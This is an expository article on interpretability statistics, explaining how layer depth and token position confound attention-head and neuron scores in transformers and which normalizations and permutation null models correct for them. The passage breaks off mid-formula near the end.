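# Depth and token-position confounds in attention-head and neuron statistics, and the null models that correct for them

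## What head and neuron statistics measure, and how a confound enters

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. In language models, researchers often compute a score for every attention head, neuron or layer, rank these components by score, and attribute a function to the highest-scoring ones. For example, they call a head that scores high on a copying test a "copying head", and if a simple classifier can recover grammar from a layer, they conclude that the model handles grammar there.

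These statistics also vary with factors that may be unrelated to function, especially the layer of the head or neuron and the position of the measured tokens in the text. A head can score high mainly because it is in layer 30. Two scores can correlate strongly across a model's heads because both increase with depth. Most checks that researchers use for these confounds compare the observed scores with those expected if the claimed effect were absent.

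### The parts of a decoder transformer

Most language models that generate text are decoder-only transformers. Such a model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. In each layer, the attention block adds a vector to the stream, and then the feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

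Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several parallel heads, each with its own weight matrices. At each position, a head computes a query from the residual stream there, and a key and a value from the stream at every position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, measures how well the two match, and a softmax over these scores yields attention weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and maps it through an output matrix back into the residual stream. A causal mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so the token at position 5 can attend to positions 1 to 5, and the first token can attend only to itself.

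The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix. The function's outputs are the neuron activations, and each neuron adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation.

Modern models also normalize the stream before each block, usually with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, omits the subtraction. The block receives a rescaled copy, while the stream itself keeps every earlier addition at full size. This normalization therefore doesn't limit the stream vector's length, which in many models grows roughly exponentially with depth.

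Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can isolate the contribution of a single head or MLP. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats this additivity as the key feature of the residual stream, and most of the scores below depend on it.

### Six families of statistic

A component is any part of a network that a researcher scores on its own, such as a head, a neuron, a learned feature or a whole layer. A per-component statistic is a number computed for each component. Most such statistics in the literature fall into six families.

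Attention-pattern scores summarize where a head attends. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) fed its model 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens repeated once, and averaged the diagonal of each head's attention matrix. A high average marks an "identity head", in which each token attends to its own position. The same inputs yield scores for previous-token heads and for induction heads, which attend from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence.

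Output norms measure the size of the vector that a head moves, which attention weights leave out. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared prompts in which a user asserts a wrong answer with those in which the user asserts a right one. Each head's score, called its write norm, is the length of the difference between the head's average contributions to the residual stream in the two conditions, taken at the last token of the prompt.

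Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by one token's unembedding vector to estimate how much the component raised or lowered that token's logit. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applied it to a model that places digits in a grid, and found a head that lowers a digit's logit throughout any column already containing that digit. The estimate omits the component's effects through later layers. The model also normalizes the final stream before unembedding it, as the output formula in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows, so the contributions add up only if one treats the normalizing scale as a constant.

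Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, and the score is the resulting change in behaviour. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small four words followed by the first three of them again, then zeroed each of its 144 heads in turn and recorded how much the log-probability of the fourth word fell. The same study shows how easily such a score can measure something other than the effect of removing a head. Existing code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output after the output matrix had already mixed all the heads together. Its scores correlated at 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. Activation patching instead replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, swapping in one MLP output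 changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

Probe accuracy measures how well a small classifier, trained to predict a property from a model's activations, performs on examples outside its training set. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trained one on each layer of BERT, an older encoder model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. High accuracy at a layer shows that the information can be recovered there, but does not show that the model uses it there.

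The last family of statistics describes the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. A common one is density, the share of tokens on which a feature is active. A feature active on 3 of every 1,000 tokens has a density of 0.003.

### Confounds, null models and exchangeability

A confound is a variable that moves both of the quantities under comparison and so creates or hides an association between them. Depth is an obvious candidate whenever the data points are heads drawn from the whole model. Pandey reports that write norms for sycophancy and for judging false statements correlate at 0.80 to 0.97 across all heads, in thirteen model versions. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) correlates a "brain score" for each head with several other head scores in the same pooled fashion. Any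 trend with depth that two such scores share feeds straight into the coefficient. (Pandey also tests the overlap between the top heads against a null model that respects layers, and the overlap survives in all eight models tested.)

Depth can also carry real signal, though. When *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) mapped heads from several architectures into one space by their activation patterns, the heads clustered by relative depth (the layer index divided by the number of layers). If a head's function depends on its relative depth, correcting for depth removes some of that signal. This loss matters for a claim about layers, such as "retrieval happens late", because depth is the subject of the claim. Depth is a confound when the claim is about one head compared with its neighbours, such as "this head does retrieval".

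Two scores can agree on the layers where retrieval happens and still pick mostly different heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B by their contribution to the logits and by activation patching. The top ten heads under both scores were in the upper layers, which supports the claim that retrieval happens late. But the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen and three in Gemma.

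A null model is a rule for generating the scores one would expect if the claimed effect were absent and everything else stayed the same. The definition predates interpretability. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* gives essentially the same one for studies of which animals associate, where the rule might shuffle companions while leaving each sighting at its location. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks, using null models that keep the architecture but disrupt the computation under study, for instance by randomizing the weights, rotating the representations or shuffling the labels. Everything else has to stay the same because, if the rule lets depth vary along with the effect, a high score relative to the null may reflect either one.

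A shuffle test requires exchangeability, meaning that relabelling the items leaves their joint distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from brain imaging. Suppose the null hypothesis is that men and women have the same average, and suppose age affects the measurement. Then younger and older subjects are not exchangeable even if sex makes no difference, and an unrestricted shuffle tests the wrong hypothesis. Similarly, heads in layer 2 and layer 30 are not exchangeable when the score drifts with depth. One remedy is to shuffle only within blocks of exchangeable items, which for heads usually means within a layer.

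A permutation test then reduces to counting. Draw B values of the statistic from the null, let k be the number that match or exceed the observed value, and report

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

The ones added to k and B count the observed value. If the null is true, that value is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 values, and the chance that k or fewer of the others reach it is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate the error from using k/B instead. With 1,000 draws and a threshold of 0.001, their formula gives a false-positive rate of 2/1,001, about double the threshold. For 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each, they expect around 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. By the same arithmetic,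 testing 5,120 heads, the number in Llama-3.1-70B, would produce about five spurious zeros.

Huang uses the corrected formula. Ablating the five heads with the largest effects lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, measured on examples not used to select them. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give. The formula is exact when the draws are all distinct and slightly conservative when they can repeat, but it does not correct for a bad null model.

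### Six heads in two layers

A toy example shows how badly a pooled correlation can go wrong. Two metrics score three heads in an early layer and three in a late layer:

| Head | Layer | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | early | 1 | 3 |
| B | early | 2 | 2 |
| C | early | 3 | 1 |
| D | late | 11 | 13 |
| E | late | 12 | 12 |
| F | late | 13 | 11 |

Within each layer, the correlation between the two metrics is −1, and the head that ranks first on one ranks last on the other. Across all six heads pooled together, the correlation is about +0.95.

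Both metrics have an overall mean of 7. The products of each head's two deviations from that mean sum to 146, with 150 coming from the gap between the layers and −4 from the differences among heads within layers. The squared deviations sum to 154 for either metric, so the correlation is 146/154, or about 0.95. For a gap of d between the layers, the correlation is (1.5d² − 4)/(1.5d² + 4), which is positive when d exceeds about 1.6. Switching to ranks shrinks the gap from 10 to 3, but Spearman's rank correlation is still +0.54.

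A permutation test that shuffles values across layers doesn't help either. There are 720 ways to assign the six values of metric 2 to the six heads, and 36 of them, counting the observed one, give a correlation at least as high as the observed one. That makes p = 36/720 = 0.05, which many papers would report as significant. Those 36 are exactly the arrangements that keep each layer's values in that layer. If we shuffle only within layers, every possible arrangement gives a correlation at least as high as the observed one, so p = 1.

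Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that it is more common than published reports suggest. It also occurs in language-model metrics. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity of a model's embeddings predicts how well the model transfers between African languages at recognizing names. The correlation was −0.18 over 396 cases from three models, but within each model it was positive, from +0.37 to +0.60. Models with higher average similarity tended to have lower average performance.

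*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits heads that a published method identifies as carriers of social bias. Across four prompt styles, the heads' score correlated with response length at −0.758, but within the styles the correlations were −0.679, −0.277, −0.025 and +0.224. Prompt style, the grouping variable here, alone explained 64% of the variance in the score. The pooled correlation therefore does not prove that the score merely tracks length. The within-style correlations differ in sign, which is probably more typical of real data than the −1 in the toy example.

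The toy example assumes a gap of ten between the layers. In trained models, several effects can produce such a gap or distort scores in a similar way. The most direct is the growth of activation norms. Alam standardizes scores within each layer because standardizing them all together "ranks layers, not heads". Token position matters because the causal mask gives late tokens many more predecessors than early ones. Attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention although they carry little content, can dominate any average of attention weights, which is why *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) leaves the first token out of its permutation test. When the texts being compared contain different mixes of tokens, a feature for commas can be mistaken for a feature of whichever text has more of them. Searching over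 layers for the highest score also inflates that score. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) plots the best head at each depth, calls those curves "selection-contaminated", and adds a second set that averages over all 32 heads in each layer.

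## Growth of activation norms with depth

Most current language models normalize each block's input but not the residual stream itself, a design called Pre-LN. In these models the stream's norm usually rises from layer to layer, and any score that depends on activation size tends to rise with it, whatever the component does.

### Why the residual stream lengthens

Some of the growth comes just from adding layer outputs together. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter et al., 2025) considers L layer outputs of length 1 that point in independent random directions. The squared length of their sum equals the L squared lengths plus the dot products between different outputs, which average zero. The expected squared norm is therefore L, and the norm is about √L, which would be about 6.9 after 48 layers.

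Trained models often depart from square-root growth. In 2023, interpretability researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and found that the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over 48 layers, that rate would give a total factor of 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8.3. Square-root growth gives a similar total, 6.9, so the two curves have to be distinguished by their shape. From layer 5 to layer 41, square-root growth would increase the norm by a factor of 2.9, slowing from about 10% per layer to about 1%, while a steady 4.5% per layer increases it by a factor of 4.9. Most of the other open models in the comparison also had long stretches of exponential growth. The exceptions were the smallest GPT-2 models, where the norm grew faster than exponentially, and some models from the research group EleutherAI, where it fell in places.

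Steady percentage growth requires later layers to write longer vectors. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, an output must be about 30% as long as the stream if it is perpendicular to it (√(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.044), but only 4.5% as long if it points in the same direction. GPT-2 XL falls between these cases, because its outputs are too short to explain the growth unless they point partly along the stream.

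In GPT-2 XL, the norms of attention and MLP outputs grow with depth at roughly the same rate as the residual stream's norm, but attention outputs grow more slowly than the stream from about layer 30. In attention, the norms of the combined value and output matrices grow at about the same rate as the outputs. No single MLP weight matrix grows that way, but the share of active neurons rises from about layer 5 to layer 20, and between layers 30 and 43 the MLPs' output norms grow exponentially with depth even when the inputs are random and of fixed size. Much of the growth therefore comes from the parameters and doesn't depend on the text.

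It is less clear why training would produce such parameters. The explanation proposed with the 2023 measurement is that normalization makes old content easier to outweigh than to cancel. To erase an earlier vector, a block has to add its exact negative, but it receives a rescaled copy of the stream, so it has no direct access to the vector's true length. Writing new content slightly larger than the old is easier, and the next normalization then shrinks the old content's share. If the norm grows 4.5% per layer, a vector written 25 layers ago has about a third of its original relative size.

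Two observations fit this account. First, when each block of GPT-2 XL receives only the outputs of the most recent k layers, the loss falls as k rises, most steeply between 10 and 25, and then levels off. Part of the levelling off is built into the test, because raising k beyond 25 changes nothing for the first 25 layers. Second, the norm of the first token's stream rises steeply and then falls back. In these runs the first token was always the same end-of-text marker, and it can attend only to itself, so its stream is the same in every text and should be easy to cancel. The falling norms in the EleutherAI models are harder to explain, unless those models can predict the normalizing scale well enough to cancel other content too.

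Franke and colleagues explain the growth without appealing to erasing. For layer L + 1 to have much influence on a sum of length √L, its output must have a similar length, so each layer's output has to be larger than the last. They suspect that the larger outputs come from the learned scale in each block's normalization, since regularization keeps the weights small. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) emphasizes that a large stream has almost no downside in the forward pass, where the next block depends mostly on the stream's direction, but has consequences in the backward pass, where gradients are computed. These accounts are compatible, and the growth curves alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

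### The curse of depth

The backward pass is where norm growth became a problem for model builders as well as for interpretability. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the name "curse of depth" to the tendency of later layers to contribute less than earlier ones, and traced it to Pre-LN. Normalization divides the stream by σ, the standard deviation of its entries, so a small change in the stream reaches the block shrunk by 1/σ. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is then

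∂x₍ₗ₊₁₎ / ∂xₗ = I + (a term of order 1/σₗ),

where I is the identity. As σ grows, the second term fades and the layer comes close to passing its input through unchanged.

The rate at which this term shrinks is unsettled. Sun and colleagues bound the growth of σ² between linear and exponential in depth, and their proof that the gradient through a very deep network stays below a fixed constant requires exponential growth. But their recursion multiplies σ² by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer, which gives roughly quadratic growth with the constants set to one. In *SpanNorm*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) take the growth to be linear, so the term shrinks as 1/√l at layer l. The layer approaches the identity in all of these cases, but at different rates.

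To test the effect on behaviour, Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from several models without retraining. In the Pre-LN models, removing any one of a wide range of layers beyond the 18th caused little loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In BERT-Large, which normalizes the stream after each addition (Post-LN), removing late layers hurt most. Because that comparison mixes different models and tests, better evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter models that they trained from scratch, identical except for the placement of normalization, which showed the same reversal.

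In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) compared models that differed only in number of layers, from 12 to 32. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and called the layer useful if the loss then rose by more than 10%. The share of useful layers fell from 0.75 in the 12-layer model to 0.53 in the 32-layer model. Their table of effective layers gives different fractions, 12 of 12 and 18 of 32, but these also fall with depth. The 32-layer model still predicted text better than the 12-layer one, so the added layers contributed something. Stronger weight decay, longer training texts, sharing keys and values among heads, and routing each token to a few of many MLPs were all associated with slower variance growth and more useful layers.

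Several designs limit the growth directly. Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model, it kept the final layer's variance at about 25, compared with 175 under ordinary Pre-LN, which makes the activation norm about 2.6 times smaller. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. Scaling only the MLP outputs lowered perplexity to 26.43, while scaling only the attention outputs raised it slightly, to 26.89. This suggests that growth from the MLPs is more harmful, although perplexity measures that harm only indirectly.

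*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces normalization with a bounded function and proves that, under suitable settings, this gives a smaller variance than LayerNorm Scaling. *Peri-LN* (2025) normalizes each block's output as well as its input. SpanNorm resets the variance at the end of every block. nGPT removes the growth by rescaling the residual stream to length 1 after each addition. Franke and colleagues' approximation of nGPT takes less compute but only reduces the growth.

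Slower norm growth doesn't reliably make deep layers useful, though. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with LayerNorm Scaling, and they reached their final predictions at an earlier layer than the unmodified baseline. Adding layers gradually during training worked better. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained much deeper networks and found that LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-LN got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 and regressed only at 512. Norm growth is therefore at most part of why late layers do little.

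How much activation norms grow with depth depends on the architecture and the training recipe, so a raw-norm cutoff for scoring components that works in one model may be far off in another.

### Scores that inherit the growth

Growth in the residual stream's norm affects raw output norms the most. Suppose a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 XL and a head in layer 41 each write a vector one-hundredth as long as the stream. The later head's output is 4.9 times as long, so a ranking by output norm puts it first. Pandey's write norms have the same problem. The norms of a head's value vectors are less directly affected, because the head computes them from the normalized stream. They grow only if the learned scale or the value weights grow, so any drift with depth has to be checked in each model.

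A perturbation of fixed size has the opposite bias. Researchers often add a steering vector to the stream, meaning a vector chosen to push the model's behaviour in some direction, and compare the effect across layers. The next block normalizes its input, so what matters is mainly how far the vector turns the stream. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream and as long as the stream at layer 5, it turns the stream there by 45 degrees. At layer 41 the same vector turns it by about 12 degrees. A finding that early layers are easier to steer could therefore reflect nothing but the lengths. Making the vector a fixed fraction of the stream's norm removes this difference, but an early vector still passes through more layers before it reaches the output. (Control vectors raise a similar problem and need matching norms, as a later section explains.)

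The growth of activation norms seems to affect probes fairly little. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes to recover grammatical links between words, once from the raw residual stream and once from its normalized version. The best scores were 0.7755 and 0.7741, at neighbouring layers. Scores differed by 0.005 on average, and by more than 0.015 only at the deepest layers, where the raw norm rises sharply.

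Gradient-based importance combines two opposing trends. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, attached a switch ξₕ to each head, equal to 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and measured how strongly the loss ℒ responds to the switch:

Iₕ = E |∂ℒ/∂ξₕ| = E |Attₕ · ∂ℒ/∂Attₕ|.

Attₕ is the head's output, and E is an average over texts. In a Pre-LN model, the norm of Attₕ tends to grow with depth. The gradient tends to shrink, because a change of a given size has less effect on later blocks when the residual stream has a larger norm. The product is steadier than either factor, but the two trends don't necessarily cancel.

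### Direct logit attribution and the frozen scale

*Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes out the identity behind direct logit attribution. If zᵢ are the component outputs and s is the scale that the last normalization applies to their sum, then

logits = W(s ⊙ Σ zᵢ) = Σ W(s ⊙ zᵢ),

where W is the unembedding matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each term on the right is one component's contribution.

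All components share the same s, so late heads, which write longer vectors, tend to get larger contributions even if each head's output is the same fraction of the stream at its own layer. This is a real property of the final logits, since the late vectors make up more of the final stream. But it is misleading to read the contribution as a head's total importance, which includes its effects through later layers. Size could also partly explain why the retrieval heads described earlier ranked highest in the upper layers, although the top heads found by activation patching, which does include the later effects, were also there.

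The identity is exact for the run in which s is measured. However, a component's contribution may not accurately predict the effect of removing it, because removal changes the length of the stream and therefore s. Direct logit attribution keeps the original s, which is called freezing LayerNorm.

The error has a simple form. Let r be the final stream, c the component's output and u the unembedding vector of one token, and let σ(·) be the size by which the normalization divides. Leaving out the mean subtraction and the learned scale and shift, the estimate and the true direct effect are

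estimate = c·u / σ(r)

true effect = r·u / σ(r) − (r − c)·u / σ(r − c).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

(r − c)·u × [1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c)].

The error is therefore the rest of the stream's contribution multiplied by the change in scale. It can be large even when c contributes little. Suppose c adds 0.5 to a logit, everything else adds 10, and removing c makes the stream 5% shorter. The remaining 10 becomes 10/0.95, or about 10.53. The logit was 10.5 with c, so c's true effect is about −0.03, but direct logit attribution gives +0.5.

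Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small. They computed both quantities for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute difference was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). With an error this large, freezing the scale is not a harmless approximation, at least when the estimate is used as a substitute for removing a head.

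They then built models without LayerNorm by replacing σ with a fixed average value, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuning after each replacement so that the model could adapt. The error in the resulting GPT-2 Small was 0%, because the two formulas are the same when σ is constant. A control model fine-tuned for the same 300 steps with LayerNorm left in had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone didn't help. On text filtered to resemble the training data, the loss was 2.81 for the control and 2.88 for the model without LayerNorm. The attributions are therefore exact for a model that differs slightly from the original.

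In the same models, freezing the normalization scale misses the effect of some neurons. The last MLP of GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" that affect all logits almost equally, so they barely change the order of the predictions, but they change the length of the final residual stream. The normalization turns that change in length into a sharper or flatter probability distribution. Replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons with their averages increased the loss in the original model and had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

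Removing LayerNorm doesn't make every score more accurate, though. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, was no more accurate in the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Small than in the fine-tuned control. Its errors there probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network.

### Dividing out the layer

For most other scores, the usual remedy is to divide by something measured at the same layer. The most direct choice is the norm of the residual stream that the layer receives:

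relative contribution = ‖aₗₕ‖ / ‖xₗ‖,

where aₗₕ is the output of head h in layer l and xₗ is the stream. Kapl and colleagues use this ratio for whole attention blocks. For the effects of removing a layer, Muhtar and colleagues divide the change in each later layer's output by the normal length of that output. Both ratios preserve differences between layers, so they can still show that the heads of one layer write more, relative to the stream, than the heads of another.

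Using one divisor per layer is reasonable only if the residual stream's norm varies little from token to token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found tightly concentrated norms in seven models, using 40 prompts per model. The first token is an exception. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that its norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, close to ten times the norm at other positions. If the first token in a ten-token prompt has norm 3,600 and the other nine have norm 400, the average is 720, almost twice the typical value. Dividing by each token's own norm, or leaving out the first position, avoids this problem.

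The second option is the layer-relative score, which divides a component's score by the average in its layer:

layer-relative score = sₗₕ / [(1/H) Σⱼ sₗⱼ],

where H is the number of heads in the layer. A score of 2 means twice the layer's average. The formula works for any score that can't be negative, including norms and gradient importance. It breaks down for signed scores such as logit contributions, whose average can be close to zero. (Some of the twelve scores in a study of inactive heads, discussed under attention sinks, are of this type.)

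Following a recommendation from research on image networks, Michel and colleagues used a similar formula in 2019, dividing each head's importance score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. By pruning the lowest-scoring heads first, they could remove up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT with no noticeable loss in performance. Both models are Post-LN, so the normalization was not correcting for the growth of a Pre-LN stream.

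Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) supported that recommendation with evidence in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They removed each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, an image classifier, and compared the resulting changes in loss with scores that take less computation. A gradient score like the one above had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the changes in loss within layers, but only 0.14 across the whole network. Per-layer normalization raised the network-wide correlation to 0.73, so the low correlation had come almost entirely from mismatched scales between layers. But for a score based on the size of the weights, in another image network, normalization reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.44 because it removed informative differences between layers.

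The third option keeps only a head's rank within its layer. Outliers have little effect on ranks, whereas a single huge score raises the layer's average and so lowers every other head in the layer relative to it. But ranks ignore the distances between scores. Every layer has a top-ranked head, even if its lead is tiny or all the scores in the layer are noise.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Each of three layers has four heads:

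| Layer | Stream norm | Head output norms | Divided by stream norm | Divided by layer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.10 each | 1 each |
| Middle | 100 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.01 each | 1 each |
| Late | 250 | 10, 5, 5, 0 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.02, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |

The first late head ranks highest by raw norm, but all four early heads rank above it after dividing by the residual stream norm. Dividing by the layer mean instead puts the first late head back on top. It also makes the early and middle layers look identical, although the early heads write ten times as much as the middle heads relative to the stream. Ranking heads within each layer gives a four-way tie in both the early and middle layers.

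Dividing by the stream norm discards absolute size, which still matters for the direct effect on the logits because every output shares one final scale. It also ignores direction, so an output with a large norm gets a high score even if it does nothing for the task. Dividing by the layer mean, or ranking within the layer, discards what a layer's heads have in common, so a layer whose heads all matter looks the same as one whose heads all do little.

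Scores normalized within each layer can hide large differences in importance between layers. When Michel and colleagues reduced the last encoder-decoder attention layer of their translation model to its single best head, translation quality fell by 13.6 BLEU points from about 36. In most other layers, one head was enough. Their normalization still gives the head scores in every layer the same sum of squares. Sun and colleagues could remove many late layers from Pre-LN models with almost no loss, but if each head's score is divided by its layer's average, the heads in those layers still average 1. A head there can score 3 and matter less than a head that scores 0.5 in an early layer. Reporting each layer's average next to the relative scores would show this difference.

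## Token-position signals that exist before training

Most transformers receive word order through a positional encoding, such as a learned vector for each position that the model adds to the token's own vector. In a causal transformer without one, the causal mask still makes activations differ systematically between early and late tokens, even when all the weights are random. So if a score varies with position in a trained model, the variation may not come from training.

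### Why later tokens get shorter outputs

In an untrained network, queries and keys match only by chance, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can attend to. The token at position m receives roughly the average of m value vectors. Random vectors partly cancel in an average, so the output shrinks as m grows.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, calculated the size of this effect in the first attention block of a model with no positional encoding. The model has d = 768 dimensions and H = 12 heads, its weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.02, and its inputs are independent random vectors. The calculation goes as follows:

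1. LayerNorm gives each entry of an input vector a variance of 1.
2. Each entry of a value vector is a sum of d products of a weight and an input entry. Each product has variance σ², so the sum has variance dσ², or about 0.31.
3. The attention scores that enter the softmax have variance d²σ⁴/H, or about 0.0079. Scores this close together give every available token a weight near 1/m.
4. Averaging m independent value vectors divides their variance by m, which leaves dσ²/m.
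5. The output matrix again sums d products with random weights, which multiplies the variance by dσ².

The variance of each entry of the attention output at position m is therefore

Var(oₘ) = d²σ⁴/m ≈ 0.094/m.

The variance is then 0.094 at position 1, 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00094 at position 100. The typical norm of the output vector is the square root of 768 times the variance, or about 8.5, 2.7 and 0.85. So even in an untrained network, the average output norm will be higher over the last tokens of short prompts than over the last tokens of long prompts.

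The block adds this output to the residual stream, where the token's own vector has variance σ². The attention term is larger up to about position 236. The next LayerNorm rescales every token's vector to the same overall variance but preserves the mixture, so early vectors still consist mostly of attention output and late ones mostly of the token's own vector. Chi and colleagues show that the variances of individual entries still depend on m.

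This signal requires a causal mask. BERT has none, so every token attends to all L tokens in the sequence, and the variance is d²σ⁴/L at every position.

To check that position is recoverable, Chi and colleagues froze a 12-layer random network, fed it sequences of 512 random vectors, and trained a small classifier to predict each vector's position from the network's activations. The classifier did better than always guessing the middle of the sequence, which gives an average error of 128 positions, and it improved as they added layers. Late positions are hard to tell apart, probably because the variance given by the formula falls by only about 0.00005 between positions 400 and 500, compared with 0.085 between positions 1 and 10.

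They then trained a model without positional encodings on web text. Its lowest layer still had nearly even attention and a variance that decayed with position much as the formula predicts, but the higher layers deviated from the formula. Real text also violates the assumption that inputs are independent, because repeated words have similar value vectors, and averages of similar vectors shrink more slowly. I therefore expect the formula to describe only the lowest layers of a trained network at best.

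### Position in the direction of activations

The direction of activations also depends on position, and this signal seems to survive training better. The averages of value vectors at two nearby positions share most of their terms. If attention is uniform and the value vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions k and n, where k < n, is √(k/n). This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 but 0.32 for positions 10 and 100.

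Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured how often a token's vector is more similar to a nearer predecessor's vector than to a farther one's, where chance is 0.5. They used six-layer networks without positional encodings on four tasks with strings of digits, such as addition and reversal. The score was at least 0.97 after every layer in the untrained networks and ranged from 0.76 to 0.99 in the trained ones. After training, vector length was a much worse guide to position, and in one example the last layer's lengths were in reverse order. Correcting for vector length alone therefore leaves much of the positional signal in place.

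Even the predictions of an untrained network can depend on length. The activation function in the MLPs turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, which pushes the vectors of all texts in a common direction, and attention strengthens the push by averaging away differences between tokens. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. With one random seed, a single token was the top prediction for 5.2% of sequences of length 64 and 10.2% of sequences of length 1,024, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. (The preference was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, below 0.1%, and did not grow steadily with length.)

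### Influence across the context

Position also affects how much each input token matters to the final output, which is what gradient-based scores measure. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the pattern for a random network from the same near-even attention. Suppose a context has four tokens, and consider how much of each one reaches the last position:

| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
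|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

With even causal attention over four tokens, the last position in the first layer weights all four equally. In the second layer, it averages four vectors that are themselves averages, and token 1 contributes to all of them but token 4 to only one. Adding layers increases the imbalance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in an attention-only network, all influence converges on the first token as depth grows.

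Trained models don't show this collapse because the residual connection carries the last token's own vector past each attention block undiluted. This raises the right end of the profile and makes it U-shaped, with high influence at both ends and low influence in the middle.

For long contexts and attention alone, Chowdhury gives the influence density at position x, measured as a fraction of the context, as

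ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!,

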